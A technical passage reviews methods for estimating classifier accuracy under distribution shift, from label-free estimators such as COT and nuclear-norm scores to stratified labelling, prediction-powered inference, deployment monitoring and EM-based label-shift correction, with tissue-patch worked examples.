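Each input that COT matches to a label other than the model's top prediction adds at least 0.5 to the sum that COT averages over all inputs, because only the top class can have a probability above one half. The share of such inputs is at least the total variation distance between the predicted class shares and the source class shares, so the COT error estimate is at least half that distance. If the target has the same class shares as the source, the COT estimate therefore can't be near zero when the predictions are heavily skewed, whereas an estimate based on average confidence can.

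Lu and colleagues prove that one half is the best possible constant, but the histogram alone gives a stronger guarantee if the class shares are unchanged, because the true error rate is then at least the whole distance. In the four-patch example, the distance is 50%, while COT gives 40%. In the scanner example, the distance is 34.3%, COT gives 31.9% and the true error rate is 34.9%. A team willing to assume unchanged shares should therefore report the larger of COT and the distance, after allowing for chance variation in small samples.

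#### The thresholded version

An average is sensitive to a few very large costs, so Lu and colleagues also propose a thresholded version, COTT. It runs the same pairing on validation data and sets the threshold so that the share of inputs whose cost exceeds it equals the validation error rate. The estimated target error is then the share of target inputs whose cost exceeds that threshold. COTT is usually more accurate than the average, but it can overestimate the error. In the scanner example, it gives 39.7%.

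With two classes, the pairing only requires sorting the inputs by probability. With more classes, it requires a solver whose running time grows with the cube of the number of inputs. The team therefore split the inputs into batches of up to 10,000, which took about ten seconds each.

### How well it worked in 2023

Lu and colleagues calibrated each network on source data and compared the estimated error rates with the true ones. The table gives the average absolute difference in percentage points.

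| Target data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, artificial damage | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tissue patches, new hospitals | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The advantage is large for damaged photographs and new subtypes. It is smaller for the tissue patches, where a different method did best, with an average difference of 5.2 points. That method trains two networks independently and uses their disagreement rate as the estimated error rate, so it misses any error that both networks make.

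In the published results for new subtypes, two datasets have identical figures for seven of the eight methods. This is probably a copying error, so the table above leaves both out.

### Nuclear-norm estimation

Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, measured how evenly four ImageNet networks spread their predictions over the classes, for every type and severity of corruption in ImageNet-C. Across these test sets, this measure alone had a rank correlation with accuracy above 0.95 for each network.

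Their score combines spread with confidence. It puts the probabilities in a matrix P with one row per input and one column per class, and takes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It then divides by the largest value possible for a matrix of that size:

score = (sum of singular values of P) / √(min(n, K) · n)

where n is the number of inputs and K the number of classes. Four inputs and two classes are enough to show what the score rewards:

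| Predictions | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully confident, two inputs in each class | 1.00 |
| Fully confident, all four in one class | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class on every input | 0.50 |
| The four patches in the COT example | 0.70 |

Average confidence would give the first two rows the same rating.

To convert the nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate, a team has to fit a line relating it to accuracy on labelled test sets, such as artificially damaged copies of the validation data. Deng, Suh and colleagues measured how well such a line fits across 95 damaged test sets in each of three settings. The nuclear norm explained 98% to 99% of the variation in accuracy, on average over the networks in each setting. Thresholded confidence explained 92% for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 but only 73% for 200 species of birds. For one bird classifier, the nuclear norm explained 99% of the variation and thresholded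 confidence explained 35%.

#### When the true classes are unequal

A score that favours even predictions penalises a model for correctly predicting uneven classes. Deng, Suh and colleagues tested the effect on one such score, the nuclear norm, by removing images from ImageNet-C until the rarest class had a fraction m of the images in the most common class. The nuclear norm still worked well at m = 0.4 and above. At 0.2 and below, thresholded confidence was more stable, and at 0.1 the nuclear norm's estimates were inaccurate.

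The formula explains the direction of this result. When every prediction is fully confident, the score is the sum of the square roots of the predicted shares, divided by √K. With class sizes that fall exponentially, as in this test, a perfect classifier would score about 0.99 at m = 0.4, 0.97 at 0.2 and 0.95 at 0.1. A line fitted on balanced data would therefore underestimate its accuracy in each case. The team suggests comparing predictions with an uneven distribution instead, but that distribution must be known.

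### The assumption about true class shares

COT assumes that the target classes have the same shares as the source classes, and the nuclear norm assumes that the target classes are roughly equal in size. Both therefore treat a skewed histogram of predictions as evidence of error, although the histogram alone can't show whether the predictions are wrong or the target classes are themselves skewed.

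At both hypothetical hospitals from the first section, a model trained on a balanced source domain predicts "normal" 85% of the time. Its error rate is 1% at the first hospital and 36% at the second, where a new stain hides most tumours. If the model is fully confident in every prediction, COT estimates a 35% error rate at both hospitals, which is nearly right for the second, while average confidence estimates no errors at either, which is nearly right for the first. The nuclear norm also gives both hospitals the same score.

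The online comments show the same failure in real data. Class shares differed between source and target, and Lu and colleagues say this is why COTT overestimated the error. Average confidence did better on this data, but it also relies on an assumption, that the link between confidence and correctness holds. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that this link will fail if the relationship between inputs and labels changes.

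Other estimators relax one assumption but add another. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the class shares to change along with a few input features, and reports up to 66% less estimation error than standard approaches on real datasets. Its guarantee requires the remaining features to be only weakly correlated, which is more plausible for tabular patient records than for image pixels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) tracks a change step by step and collects some labels along the way. This suits slow drift, such as changes in yearbook portraits over decades, but not abrupt shifts, such as a laboratory switching to a different stain.

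Estimating accuracy may require some labels. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves, for a general two-class version of the problem, that an evaluator needs a minimum number of labelled points no matter how many unlabelled points it has.

### Which estimators do best now

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 18 test settings, mostly everyday photographs with artificial damage or natural changes, and introduces FRAP. FRAP uses a second, broadly trained model such as CLIP to classify the same images, puts the two models' probabilities on a similar scale, and averages them with more weight on the more confident model. It uses this average in place of the missing labels, then converts agreement with it into an estimated error rate using a threshold set on validation data.

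| Method | Average error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |
| COTT | 6.7 |
| FRAP with SigLIP, a similar model | 7.3 |
| COT | 7.7 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |

FRAP's lead over COTT is too small to be strong evidence that it is the better method. COT or COTT was the most accurate in nine of the 18 settings, and one of the two versions of FRAP was in seven. FRAP did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while COT and COTT did best on most of the ImageNet-based tests. Much of FRAP's advantage over average confidence doesn't come from information in CLIP's outputs, because FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points when random outputs replaced them. A variant of FRAP with SigLIP and a fixed scale had an average error of 5.7 points, the lowest in the paper.

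The transport methods also had clear failures. On handwritten digits, COTT's accuracy estimate was off by 13.8 points and average confidence by 2.0. On satellite images, the errors were 8.8 and 4.0. The paper doesn't explain this. A change in class shares would produce this pattern, and anyone with the labels could check whether one occurred. The comparison didn't include nuclear-norm estimation or a later score that Xie and Odonnat (2024) designed in *MANO* to be less vulnerable to overconfidence.

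Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for transport methods in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. They trained eight networks to find ships and buoys in sea radar, each on one recording, and tested each on 70 others made in calmer or rougher water. Their two estimators have new names but use the same calculations as COT and COTT. With two classes, the average error was 32.2 points for average confidence, 27.1 for thresholded confidence, 3.8 for COT and 2.2 for COTT. With five classes, COTT's error was 6.2 points.

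These figures aren't comparable with those for photographs, because Zang and colleagues give equal weight to each range of true error rates, which emphasises the badly degraded cases where confidence fails most. The setting also favours transport, because they assume that rough water changes the background much more than the class shares, which is reasonable for a radar watching the same stretch of sea. Where that assumption holds, the result is strong evidence for COTT.

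In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fit a separate threshold or scale for each predicted class when a model was trained on very unequal classes. They tested this on damaged photographs and on skin lesions from seven outside collections. Separate thresholds cut the average error of accuracy estimates based on thresholded confidence from 4.4 to 3.5 points. An ensemble of several estimates had an error of 3.1 points, against 4.9 for the best existing method. The paper must average these last two figures differently, since ordinary thresholding had an error of only 4.4 in the first comparison.

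The method also estimates recall for each class, which matters more than accuracy when a model neglects a rare class. Those estimates were off by about 15 points on average. When the test data contained only the two rarest classes, separate parameters reduced the error of the accuracy estimate from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful. These errors are probably large because the thresholds come from source data. A threshold fitted at Hospital 2, for example, is set without any information about how often "normal" predictions are wrong at Hospital 5.

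Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues didn't compare their method with COT, which they list as a future addition, so no published ranking covers both unequal training classes and a strong skew. For a skewed model whose true class shares are known to be stable, COTT has the best support. If the shares may have changed, a wide gap between COTT and average confidence shows how much the accuracy estimate depends on assuming they are stable, and labelling a small random sample would be a better use of time than trying a third estimator.

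## Measuring per-class accuracy with a small labelled sample

With a few hundred labelled examples from the target data, a team can estimate per-class accuracy without the assumptions that label-free estimates require. The estimate's reliability depends on which inputs the team labels and how it weights them.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Land-cover mapping, in which a model assigns each patch of a satellite image to a class such as forest or water, faces the same problem. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) requires that every input have a non-zero chance of selection. Labelling only the inputs the model is least sure about breaks this rule. It would usually overstate the error rate, and no later calculation could correct that, because the sample contains no confident predictions.

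A simple random sample follows the rule and gives unbiased recalls directly, but it includes few examples of rare classes. If a class makes up 5% of the data, it takes about 1,000 labels to get the 50 for that class that Tyukavina and colleagues suggest as a minimum. Even with 50, the estimate is rough, with a standard error of 4 percentage points for a measured accuracy of 90% and 7 points for 60%.

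The alternative is to draw a fixed number of inputs at random from each predicted class. The share of correct predictions in each group estimates that class's precision. Estimating recall takes another step because the sample no longer contains the true classes in their natural proportions.

Whichever design the team uses, labellers should not see the model's predictions, which could influence their labels. Tyukavina and colleagues consider the quality and independence of the labels more important than their number.

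### From precision to recall

Let W_i be the share of all inputs that the model predicts as class i, n_i the number of labels from that group, and n_ij the number of those that truly belong to class j. The estimated share of all inputs that the model predicts as i and that truly belong to j is

s_ij = W_i × n_ij / n_i

The other measures follow by addition:

- True share of class j: s_1j + s_2j + … + s_Kj
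- Recall of class j: s_jj divided by the true share of class j
- Accuracy: s_11 + s_22 + … + s_KK

In this illustrative example, a tissue model predicts normal for 85% of patches and tumour for 15%, and a pathologist labels 100 patches from each group.

| | Truly normal | Truly tumour | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted normal | 57 | 43 | 85% |
| Predicted tumour | 5 | 95 | 15% |

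Missed tumours make up 0.85 × 43% = 36.6% of all patches, and tumours the model found make up 0.15 × 95% = 14.3%. Tumours therefore make up 50.8% of all patches, and tumour recall is 14.3/50.8, or 28.1% using unrounded values.

| | From the raw counts | Reweighted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour share | 69.0% | 50.8% | 42.5–59.1% |
| Tumour recall | 68.8% | 28.1% | 23.4–32.7% |
| Normal recall | 91.9% | 98.5% | 97.2–99.8% |
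| Accuracy | 76.0% | 62.7% | 54.4–71.0% |

Without reweighting, tumour recall would look more than twice as high as it is. The raw counts give "tumour" and "normal" predictions equal weight, although "normal" predictions are nearly six times as common and contain all the missed tumours.

The standard error of the accuracy estimate is √Σ W_i² p_i(1 − p_i)/(n_i − 1), where p_i is the precision of class i. Recall is a ratio of two estimates, so its confidence interval needs a longer formula. Resampling the labels many times within each predicted class is an easier way to estimate the interval.

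These formulas fail when a group contains no errors, because they give a standard error of zero. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend a different type of interval in that case. For a random sample with no errors, that interval's upper limit on the error rate is 10.9% with 20 labels, 4.5% with 50 and 2.3% with 100.

The intervals also assume independent patches. If the 200 patches came from ten slides, with a correlation of 0.1 between patches on the same slide, the margins would be about 70% wider.

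### How many labels are enough

The 200 labels are enough to justify taking this model out of use, because the upper end of the interval for tumour recall is below 33%. Checking whether a correction has raised accuracy by a few percentage points would require more labels, most of which should come from the "normal" predictions.

| Labels from "normal" | Labels from "tumour" | Margin for accuracy (points) | Margin for tumour recall (points) |
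|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ±8.3 | ±4.7 |
| 100 | 200 | ±8.3 | ±4.6 |
| 200 | 100 | ±5.9 | ±3.4 |
| 280 | 100 | ±5.0 | ±2.9 |
| 800 | 100 | ±3.0 | ±1.9 |

Another 100 labels from the "tumour" predictions would change almost nothing, because that group is small and nearly all correct.

A simple random sample would be a better use of the first 200 labels here than an equal split. It would contain about 170 "normal" predictions and 30 "tumour" predictions, and the team can apply the same reweighting to it.

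| Design, 200 labels | Accuracy | Tumour recall | Precision of "tumour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, raw counts | ±6.7 | ±8.8 | ±7.9 |
| Random, reweighted | ±6.5 | ±3.9 | ±7.9 |
| 100 per predicted class, reweighted | ±8.3 | ±4.7 | ±4.3 |

Reweighting more than halves the margin for recall because, unlike the raw counts, it uses the total number of patches the model predicted as tumour, which the team knows exactly. The equal split does better only on the precision of the "tumour" predictions. The equal split would be more useful if the model predicted tumour for 1% of patches, since a random sample of 200 would then contain only about two patches predicted as tumour.

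In principle, a team can do slightly better by taking more labels from groups with more variable outcomes. This "optimal allocation" requires a guess at the error rates, and a bad guess can skew the allocation. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a map of forest loss in Nepal where a pilot sample of 100 units found no loss in one group, so the formula assigned that group no further labels. Assuming a loss rate of 0.01% instead of zero raised its allocation to 22 labels.

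*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends grouping the inputs by the model's predicted performance and labelling a sample from each group in proportion to the group's size. It recommends optimal allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated. There is little reason to expect good calibration after a domain shift, so proportional allocation is the safer default.

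### Rare classes that the model misses

Grouping by predicted class does not help much when the missed members of a rare class are scattered through a very large group. For example, if a model flags 1% of inputs with 90% precision, and 0.5% of the unflagged inputs are missed cases, its true recall is 64.5%. A sample of 100 labelled inputs from the unflagged group has a 61% chance of containing no missed cases, in which case the estimated recall would be 100%. With one missed case in the sample, the estimate would be 48%, and with two it would be 31%.

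Dividing the unflagged inputs by score gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels, provided missed cases tend to score higher than the rest. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for estimating how many rule-breaking comments remain visible on a platform. A classifier sorts the visible comments into bins, people label a random sample from each bin, and the estimate weights the bins by size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people decide the labels.

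*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests the approach on a language model that finds paragraphs about wages. Its simulation drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands of predicted probability. Compared with random sampling, this reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014, around a true recall of 0.95. The spread of the precision estimates fell only from 0.045 to 0.036. The model in this test ranked paragraphs well. If a new stain causes a classifier to label tumour patches as normal with high confidence, those patches will fall in the same band as the truly normal ones, and the gain will be much smaller.

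Labelling mistakes also matter more for rare classes. In the example with 64.5% recall, if the labellers mislabelled 1% of the negatives as positive, the estimated recall would fall to about 38% even with unlimited labels.

### What summary scores hide

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, 2PR/(P + R). A model that answers "positive" to every input has 100% recall. If half the inputs are positive, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 0.667, which can look respectable. Some language models prompted to find anomalies in computer logs have had high F1 scores even though they gave the same answer to almost every input.

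| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "positive", 50% positive | 50% | 50% | 0.667 | 0% |
| Always "positive", 95% positive | 95% | 50% | 0.974 | 0% |
| Tissue example, F1 for normal | 62.7% | 63.3% | 0.72 | 28.1% |
| Tissue example, F1 for tumour | 62.7% | 63.3% | 0.43 | 28.1% |

The last two rows describe the same predictions, so a team could report either 0.72 or 0.43 depending on which class it calls positive. Tyukavina and colleagues advise always reporting precision and recall with F1.

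Tian and colleagues show that accuracy is the average of the class recalls weighted by the true class shares, so it can change even if the model does not. With the recalls from the tissue example, the model would be 95.0% accurate at a hospital where 5% of patches were tumours, but it would miss 72% of the tumour patches. Its balanced accuracy, which is the accuracy expected if the classes were equally common, would stay at 63.3%.

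Balanced accuracy is a good single number for comparing sites or dates when there are few classes and they matter equally. But with 1,000 classes, recall on one class could fall from 80% to zero and lower the average by only 0.08 percentage points.

The lowest per-class recall is a suitable metric when no class may fail, but estimates of it from a small sample are noisy and tend to be too low. If 20 classes all had a true recall of 90% and each was measured on 50 labelled examples, the lowest of the 20 estimates would be about 81% on average. A team that sets a minimum recall should check the worst class's confidence interval before acting on the estimate, or confirm the result with new labels.

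For an audit, a table of each class's precision, recall and number of labels is usually the best choice. The full confusion matrix is needed to see what the classifier predicts in place of a missing class, and some methods for correcting predictions also require it. But ten classes have 90 kinds of error, and a few hundred labels will leave most of those cells empty or nearly empty. Reporting the few most common errors with uncertainty intervals is then more honest than printing a full matrix of percentages that look exact.

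### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's predictions on unlabelled data to make an estimate from a small labelled sample more precise. To estimate an average, such as the tumour share, a team computes

estimate = λ × (average prediction on unlabelled data) + average of (true value − λ × prediction) on labelled data

The second term measures the predictions' bias and removes it. λ controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased.

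If λ = 1 and the random sample matched the tissue example exactly, the predictions would give a tumour share of 15%. The labels would show that this is 35.8 points too low, and adding that difference would give 50.8%.

Removing the bias is different from saving labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with plenty of unlabelled data and the best λ, the method reduces the number of labels needed by about R², the squared correlation between predictions and true values. For two classes, R² follows from the true share and the two recalls:

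| Model | R² | Labels that match 1,000 labels used alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% recall on both classes, half tumour | 0.81 | 190 |
| The skewed tissue model | 0.14 | 860 |

The method therefore saves few labels for a badly skewed model, which is the kind an auditor most needs to check. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the gain as an effective sample size, the number of labels that would give an equally narrow interval without predictions. For the skewed model, 200 labels have an effective size of about 232. Reweighting the random sample gave the same gain in precision for the tumour share. Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can do better with large samples if it has only a yes-or-no prediction for each patch.

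A second model that still works on the target data could save more labelling, but there is a limit here too. According to Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a labelling model that is no more accurate than the model under test can at most halve the number of true labels needed. The savings in their experiments were smaller still.

The predictions can also make an estimate worse. In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a simulation with 200 labels gave 95% intervals with an average width of 1.15 using labels alone, 0.45 with an ideal predictor and 1.22 with a poor one. Choosing λ from the data avoids most of this harm, because λ should then be close to zero for a useless predictor.

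In the same simulation, fitting the predictor on the 200 labels and then correcting it with those same labels produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. Cross-fitting, in which each label corrects a predictor trained on the other labels, raised coverage to 94.0%. For very small samples, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* suggests intervals based on resampling instead of the usual normal approximation.

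### Alarms for harmful shifts

A one-off audit goes out of date, so some teams label a few inputs continuously. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The paper proposes testing whether performance has fallen by more than the team has decided to tolerate.

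*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* builds such a test from prediction-powered estimates. Before deployment, it computes an upper bound on the model's normal average loss. During deployment, it repeats these steps:

1. Collect a few labelled inputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones.
2. Use a predictive model to label the unlabelled inputs.
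3. Estimate the current loss from both sets, with the labelled inputs correcting the predicted labels' bias.
4. Update a lower bound on the average loss since monitoring began.
5. Raise an alarm if this lower bound exceeds the earlier upper bound plus the tolerated increase.

The lower bound stays valid however often the team checks it. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is below a preset limit, regardless of the predicted labels' quality. The method chooses λ using only earlier steps, because choosing it from the current labels could bias the estimate.

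The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, with a lenient false-alarm limit of 25%. In the image test, the monitored network classified CIFAR-10 photographs that became gradually noisier, and a larger network supplied the predicted labels. In the language-model test, a small model answered questions that became harder from step 200 onwards.

| | Loss passes the limit | Alarm with labels and predictions | Alarm with labels only |
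|---|---|---|---|
| Image test | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language-model test | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by about 20% in the image test and 12% in the language-model test. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the image test. These results are good evidence that collecting a few labels over time is worthwhile, but weaker evidence for using the predictions, whose benefit was modest and depended on the labelling model. With λ chosen from earlier steps, the alarm in the language-model test came on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

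A team without a second model can use the monitored model's own probabilities. In the image test, this produced an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone. The test used the squared difference between the probabilities and the true label as its loss. Counting errors would not work, because comparing a model's predictions with themselves always gives zero errors.

The method tracks the average loss, which may barely rise when the classifier fails on a rare class. A team could count only missed tumours as losses, but that measure would also rise if tumours became more common. The average also covers the whole period since monitoring began, so it is slow to respond to late changes. If the error rate were 5% for 10,000 steps and then jumped to 35%, the average would take another 2,000 steps to rise by 5 points. Restarting the monitor at intervals would shorten this delay,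 but the team would have to divide the false-alarm limit among the restarts.

### Labels that arrive late

If every label takes three months to arrive, the estimates are three months old but still correct for the period they describe. The problem is more serious when some labels arrive sooner than others.

Suppose that after two weeks the laboratory has confirmed 90% of the tumour patches in the tissue example but only 30% of the normal ones, because a negative result needs follow-up. Tumours would make up 75.6% of the labelled patches, instead of the true 50.8%. Measured accuracy would be 45.2% instead of 62.7%, and the precision of the "normal" predictions would be 30.6% instead of 57%. Tumour recall would still be correct, at 28.1%, as long as the delay does not depend on the model's prediction.

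If the delay depends only on the prediction, as when doctors investigate flagged patients first, precision is unaffected and the reweighting formula recovers the recalls. If the delay depends on both the prediction and the true class, the estimates of precision and recall are both unreliable.

The simplest solution is to group inputs by the date the model processed them and wait until nearly all of a group's labels have arrived. Grouping by label date would mix inputs from different periods, because some labels take longer to arrive than others. If waiting is too risky, the team can pay for quick labels on a small random sample and check them against the slower labels later.

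### Labels only for flagged cases

In many deployments, only the inputs that the model flags get labelled. If a pathologist examines only the 15% of patches that the model calls tumour, the team will learn that 95% of those calls are right, but not how many tumours are in the other 85% of patches. Tumour recall could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

More flagged cases won't narrow that range. An outside figure for the true tumour share would, because

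recall = precision × predicted share / true share

With a true share of 50.8%, the estimated recall is 95% × 15% / 50.8% = 28.1%. The histogram and the true share are enough to set an upper limit on recall, and multiplying that limit by the measured precision gives the estimate.

Without an outside figure, the team has to label some unflagged inputs at random. Suppose it examines all 1,500 flagged patches out of 10,000 and a random 2% of the other 8,500, which is 170 patches. It should find about 73 tumours among those 170. Each unflagged patch had a 1-in-50 chance of selection, so the 73 represent an estimated 3,650 missed tumours. With 1,425 tumours confirmed among the flagged patches, estimated recall is about 28%, with a margin of 3.5 points. If the 73 were not weighted, the estimate would be 95%.

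## Correcting predictions without changing the model's weights

A team can sometimes correct a classifier's skewed predictions by adjusting its outputs. This takes seconds, needs no training and is easy to undo. The right adjustment depends on whether the team knows the true class shares of the target data, and whether the inputs within each class look the same as in the source data.

### Known class shares under label shift

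Medical researchers often train a diagnostic model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then use it on a population where few people are sick. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction for this case from Bayes' rule. A model that has learned the source probabilities exactly computes

P_S(y|x) = f(x|y) P_S(y) / P_S(x)

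where f(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within class y. Under label shift, f(x|y) is the same in the target, so

P_T(y|x) = f(x|y) P_T(y) / P_T(x)

Dividing the second equation by the first eliminates f(x|y), which nobody knows:

P_T(y|x) = P_S(y|x) × [P_T(y) / P_S(y)] × [P_S(x) / P_T(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so rescaling the probabilities to add up to one cancels it. The correction therefore multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its target share to its source share, then renormalises. Adding the logarithm of that ratio to each class's logit has the same effect.

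With two classes, the correction is easiest to calculate using odds. Suppose half the training patients were sick, but only 10% of the clinic's patients are. The correction multiplies the odds of sickness by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A patient with an 80% predicted probability of sickness has odds of 4, which become 0.44, or a probability of 31%. The corrected prediction for this patient is healthy, although the symptoms are the same.

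The source share of a class here is its share in the training data, which may differ from its share in the population the data came from. As Tian and colleagues warned, applying the full ratio can overcorrect the predictions of a model that only approximates the source probabilities.

### Unknown class shares under label shift

Saerens and colleagues also give a way to estimate the target shares and correct the predictions at the same time, using the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It needs only the model's probabilities on unlabelled target inputs:

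1. Start with the source shares as the estimate of the target shares.
2. Correct every input's probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities of each class over all inputs. These averages are the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The table follows five tissue patches through the loop, for a model trained on equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

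| Patch | Tumour probability from the model | After one update of the shares | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| B | 60% | 48% | 37% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| D | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| E | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Average | 38.0% | 32.6% | 28.0% |

On the first pass, the estimate equals the source share, so the correction changes nothing and the average is 38%. The second pass multiplies the tumour odds by 0.38/0.62, or 0.61, which lowers the average to 32.6% and changes the prediction for patch B to "normal". The estimate settles at 28%.

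Five patches are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a likelihood-ratio test from the same paper confirms this. For each input, the team multiplies the model's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's estimated target share to its source share, then adds up the results. If the shares have not changed, twice the sum of the logarithms of these totals approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Here the statistic is 0.55, well below the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level.

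In their main simulation, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 artificial examples of each of two classes. They tested it on sets of 1,000 examples with different class proportions and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

| True share | EM estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
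| 30% | 33.0% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The corrected predictions were nearly as accurate as if the true shares had been known, even where the estimate was off by almost 5 points. The likelihood-ratio test detected every changed share in all ten runs and raised no false alarm when the share stayed at 50%. EM also beat inverting the confusion matrix, which estimated 18.1% when the true share was 10%. Simply counting the predictions of a model with about 90% recall on both classes would give roughly the same estimate. The comparison with EM was a little unfair, because the team measured the confusion matrix on the training data, where a network makes fewer errors than on new data.

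#### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM treats the model's probabilities as facts, so overconfidence distorts the estimate. Suppose a model trained on balanced classes has 80% recall on both, but reports 95% confidence in every prediction. In a target with 20% tumours, it predicts tumour for 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% of patches. EM then settles on

(0.32 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 30%

If the model's confidence were 80%, the estimate would be (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 20%, which is correct. Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) uses the same formula, but with measured recall where EM uses the model's confidence. Overconfidence moves the estimate towards the source share, as in the simulation by Saerens and colleagues.

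*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues) analyses an example of this kind and finds that the error grows with both the miscalibration and the change in class shares. The paper proves that EM's estimate converges on the true shares if the model is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. Calibrated here means that among inputs with the same full list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as the list states. Calibrating each class separately is not enough.

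They also explain that EM can beat BBSE because basic BBSE reduces each input to its predicted class, so a 51% prediction counts as much as a 99% one. In their experiments, calibrated EM had 2 to 10 times lower squared error than BBSE, depending on the size of the shift.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, show which kind of calibration works. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all logits by one number T. This corrects general overconfidence but can leave a class's average probability too high. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant b_i to each class:

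p_i ∝ exp(z_i / T + b_i)

The team fits T and the constants on held-out source data. The next table gives the median squared error of the estimated ratios of target to source class shares on CIFAR-10. In these tests, the class shares changed strongly, and the validation and test sets had 8,000 images each.

| Calibration | EM | BBSE using probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 |
| Temperature only | 0.0069 | 0.0009 |
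| Temperature and class constants | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

EM's error was almost nine times that of BBSE without calibration, but only about a fifth of BBSE's with the class constants. Calibration also increased EM's accuracy gain on photographs of the retina, where the team raised the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%. With 1,500 images, EM improved accuracy by 1.6 points without calibration, 2.1 with temperature scaling and 3.7 with the class constants.

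Alexandari and colleagues also recommend taking the source shares in the Bayes correction from the average calibrated probabilities on the validation data instead of the counts of true labels. For example, half the validation patches might be tumours while the model's average tumour probability is 45%. If the target is identical to the source, EM with a source share of 50% would move its estimate to 45% on the first pass and then keep moving. With a source share of 45%, the estimate stays at 45% and the predictions don't change. They prove that the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum where EM could get stuck, a possibility that had worried Saerens and colleagues.

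#### Many classes, and a newer estimator

In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani tested EM on a large public dataset and found that it helped only when there were very few classes and the model was calibrated. With more classes, it often failed to converge and made both the estimates and the probabilities worse. Alexandari and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibrated EM worked well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and had a lower error than BBSE under strong shifts.

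The two sets of experiments used different data and models, so neither establishes what will happen with others. A team can test its own model by resampling labelled validation data to several different class shares and checking whether EM recovers them. If the model fails this test, the team should not use EM to correct its predictions. Passing doesn't show that label shift holds in the real target data, because the resampled data satisfy label shift by construction.

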